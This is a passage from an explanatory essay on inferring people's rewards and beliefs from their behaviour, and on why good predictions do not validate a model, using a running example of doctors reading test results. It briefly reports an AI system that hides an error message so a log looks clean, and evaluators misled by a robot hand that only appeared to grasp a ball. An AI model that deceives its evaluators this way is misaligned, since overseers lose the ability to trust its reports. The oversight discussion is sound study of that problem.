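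They consider this unlikely in practice and prove a more reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that once a rising reward starts to make an action less attractive, further increases never make it more attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most 2/c times the divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.2.

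Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence caused by false beliefs about the world, but this bound can be too loose to help. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound allows a divergence of up to 20 when a false belief moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another.

Their experiments are more encouraging than this bound. In one, they trained a program to imitate ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, and treated the imitation as the true human. They then tried to infer the landing pad's location using models that ranged from a near-optimal player to the imitation itself. The error in the inferred location shrank as the model got closer to the imitation.

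The observer in these experiments had only one unknown number to infer, and the theory assumes that the data identify the reward. Skalse and Abate criticise this assumption and the use of squared distance, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still favour opposite behaviour. The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate's concerns guarantees for every possible reward, while the other concerns restricted problems. The example of the doctors is closer to Skalse and Abate's pessimistic case, because the observer has to estimate several numbers that can compensate for each other. Neither theory covers hidden states.

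*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers hidden states and divides the error in an estimated belief into errors from the observation model, errors from the transition model and errors carried over from earlier steps. The resulting bound relies on old errors fading. They don't fade for patients whose condition never changes, because any error in the weight given to a negative result is added to the log-odds again with each new negative result.

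### When the belief model is not known exactly

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies people who judge an AI system's work without fully understanding it. The paper cites an early experiment in which evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and sometimes approved because they thought the hand had grasped a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. An observer who knew what the evaluators believed could conclude that they valued grasping.

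In the theory, a person's rating of an outcome is the sum of her values for its features, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. Suppose a reviewer gives 5 points to a piece of valid code and doesn't notice its security flaw. If the observer knows that she missed the flaw, he learns that she values validity at 5 but nothing about how she values security. If he wrongly assumes that she saw it, and knows from other ratings that she values validity at 5, he concludes that she doesn't mind security flaws. Her rating of a second piece of valid code, with a flaw she does notice, would show whether she minds them. If she rates it −3, she values a flaw at −8.

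Lang and Forré prove that a person's ratings determine her values for all possible outcomes if the observer knows her belief model and the combinations of features she believes she sees are varied enough. This holds even if she misunderstands some outcomes, as long as the observer knows how she misunderstands them.

Small errors about an evaluator's beliefs can matter, though. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) gives an example where an evaluator sees an empty log and must guess whether the software ran without errors or the AI system hid an error message. Suppose she gives a clean run 5 points and the empty log 2. She must then value a hidden error at −5 if she thinks its probability is 30%, but at −1 if she thinks it is 50%.

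Lang and Forré show that an observer who doesn't know the true belief model can use another model that "covers" it, meaning it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any values that reproduce the ratings are correct. But a covering model always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so it has to include the true model while being restricted enough to give one answer. For example, an observer could cover Doctor D's belief model by letting the share of results she uses vary. But he then couldn't distinguish her, on unbroken runs of negative results, from a doctor who uses every result and thinks the test is wrong 45% of the time.

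The proof requires exact covering, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work. They suggest building covering models from large AI models, but they haven't tested this.

### Why accurate predictions do not validate beliefs

The most common check on a fitted model is how well it predicts actions the observer held back from the fit. This tests the belief update and the decision rule only in combination, so an error in one can hide an error in the other. If Doctors A and B act alike after every sequence of results, a model of Doctor B predicts Doctor A's held-out decisions as well as a model of Doctor A does.

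The same thing happens outside psychology. *ParetoEnsembles.jl* (2026) simulated blood clotting using a model in which six fixed rates were wrong by 30%. The fitted curves still closely matched the training data because the ten estimated parameters compensated for the errors, but their estimates became less accurate.

Shah and colleagues give an even clearer example. They moved the walls in their grids, kept the rewards the same, and tested how well each method predicted what the agent would do. These are the results for the unbiased agent without random error. The second row has one figure for each of two training procedures.

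| Method | Correct predictions in the new grids | True reward earned with the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner that began by imitating an optimal agent | 63% to 64% | 86% to 89% |
| Learned planner without that start | 63% and 72% | −4% and 3% |
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |

The method with the most accurate predictions inferred almost worthless rewards, and the least accurate method inferred the best ones. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which partly explains the low accuracies. But an observer who chose a method by its predictions would have chosen badly, even after testing those predictions in a changed environment.

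### Checks that stay within the model

Before fitting a model to real records, an observer can simulate agents with known parameters and see whether the method recovers them. *A computational framework for integrating Predictive processes with evidence Accumulation Models (PAM)* (2024) recommends this for any new cognitive model, and deliberately includes simulated people who learn suboptimally. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the model with the best score on a standard criterion had seven parameters, but the average correlation between their true and recovered values was only 0.63. Even a high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, because the correlation would be perfect if every estimate were half the true value.

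The simulated agents usually follow the fitted model, as in Interpole's simulations. An observer can make the check harder to pass by simulating agents that violate the model's assumptions. If he simulated Doctor D, who skips some results, and fitted a model in which she used every result, he would get the estimate of 45% and learn that skipped results can look like distrust of the test. But he would have to think of skipped results before he could simulate them.

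A second check is to restart the fitting algorithm from many initial values. If the runs end at different estimates with similar likelihoods, the answer depends on where the search began. Some differences are trivial, such as swapped names for the hidden states, but when they are not, choosing the run with the best fit may not help. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, starting near an optimal planner produced useful reward estimates, while other starts produced useless ones that predicted behaviour as well or better. Starting near an optimal planner amounted to assuming that the agent was nearly optimal. If all the runs agree, the observer has probably found the best fit, but the model may still be wrong.

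The observer can check directly for a suspected trade-off by profiling the likelihood. He fixes one parameter at a series of values, refits all the others each time, and plots the best log-likelihood for each value. For Doctor A, he might fix the weight of a negative result at 0.55, then 0.80, then 1.10, and refit the weight of a positive result and the required certainty. If her choices depend only on log-odds, the plot is flat, so the data can't determine the weight. By the usual rule, a 95% interval includes every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the peak.

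Profiling detects non-identifiability but not misspecification. With enough records, the plot for Doctor D would have a sharp peak near 45%, and the interval would exclude the true 40%. The observer also has to choose which parameter to fix, and may miss a trade-off that involves several others.

### Checks that bring in something new

Comparing rival models can reveal a wrong assumption if one of the rivals doesn't make it. Suppose one of Doctor D's patients has alternating test results, starting with a negative. Doctor D skips every second result, so after eleven results she has used six negatives and no positives. She is 92% sure the patient is healthy and sends him home. Under the model in which she uses every result and thinks the test is wrong 45% of the time, she would be only 55% sure. A rival model in which she skips every second result easily explains her decision.

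Researchers often compare models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters. With 1,000 decisions, each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by about 3.5 to improve a model's BIC. This penalty can rule out the correct model. In *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025), BIC often selected a simpler version of the fullest model even when the fullest model had generated the data. An observer can measure this risk by simulating data from each candidate model and counting how often the comparison selects the model that produced them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) does this with predictive accuracy as the criterion. Even a reliable comparison ranks only the models it includes, and it can't distinguish between models that predict the same behaviour.

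Predicting behaviour after a change is a stricter check if the rival explanations predict different actions. The new test that the doctors trusted distinguishes A from B but not from C, so a correct prediction about Doctor A would support C's explanation equally well. Before the change, the observer should work out what each explanation predicts. A failed prediction is also hard to interpret, because the change may have altered the agent's preferences or made her more attentive.

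Asking the agent what she believes tests the model of her beliefs without relying on assumptions about her decision rule. If Doctor D reported her confidence in a patient's health after each of five negative results, she would say 60%, 60%, 69%, 69% and 77%. The repeated figures would show that she ignores every second result, which her decisions after unbroken runs of negatives could not reveal. But being asked may make her read the results she used to skip. If the observer asks about old cases instead, she may work out what she should have believed at the time. Her answers are most useful if the observer collects them for a sample of new cases and checks whether they also predict when she stops testing.
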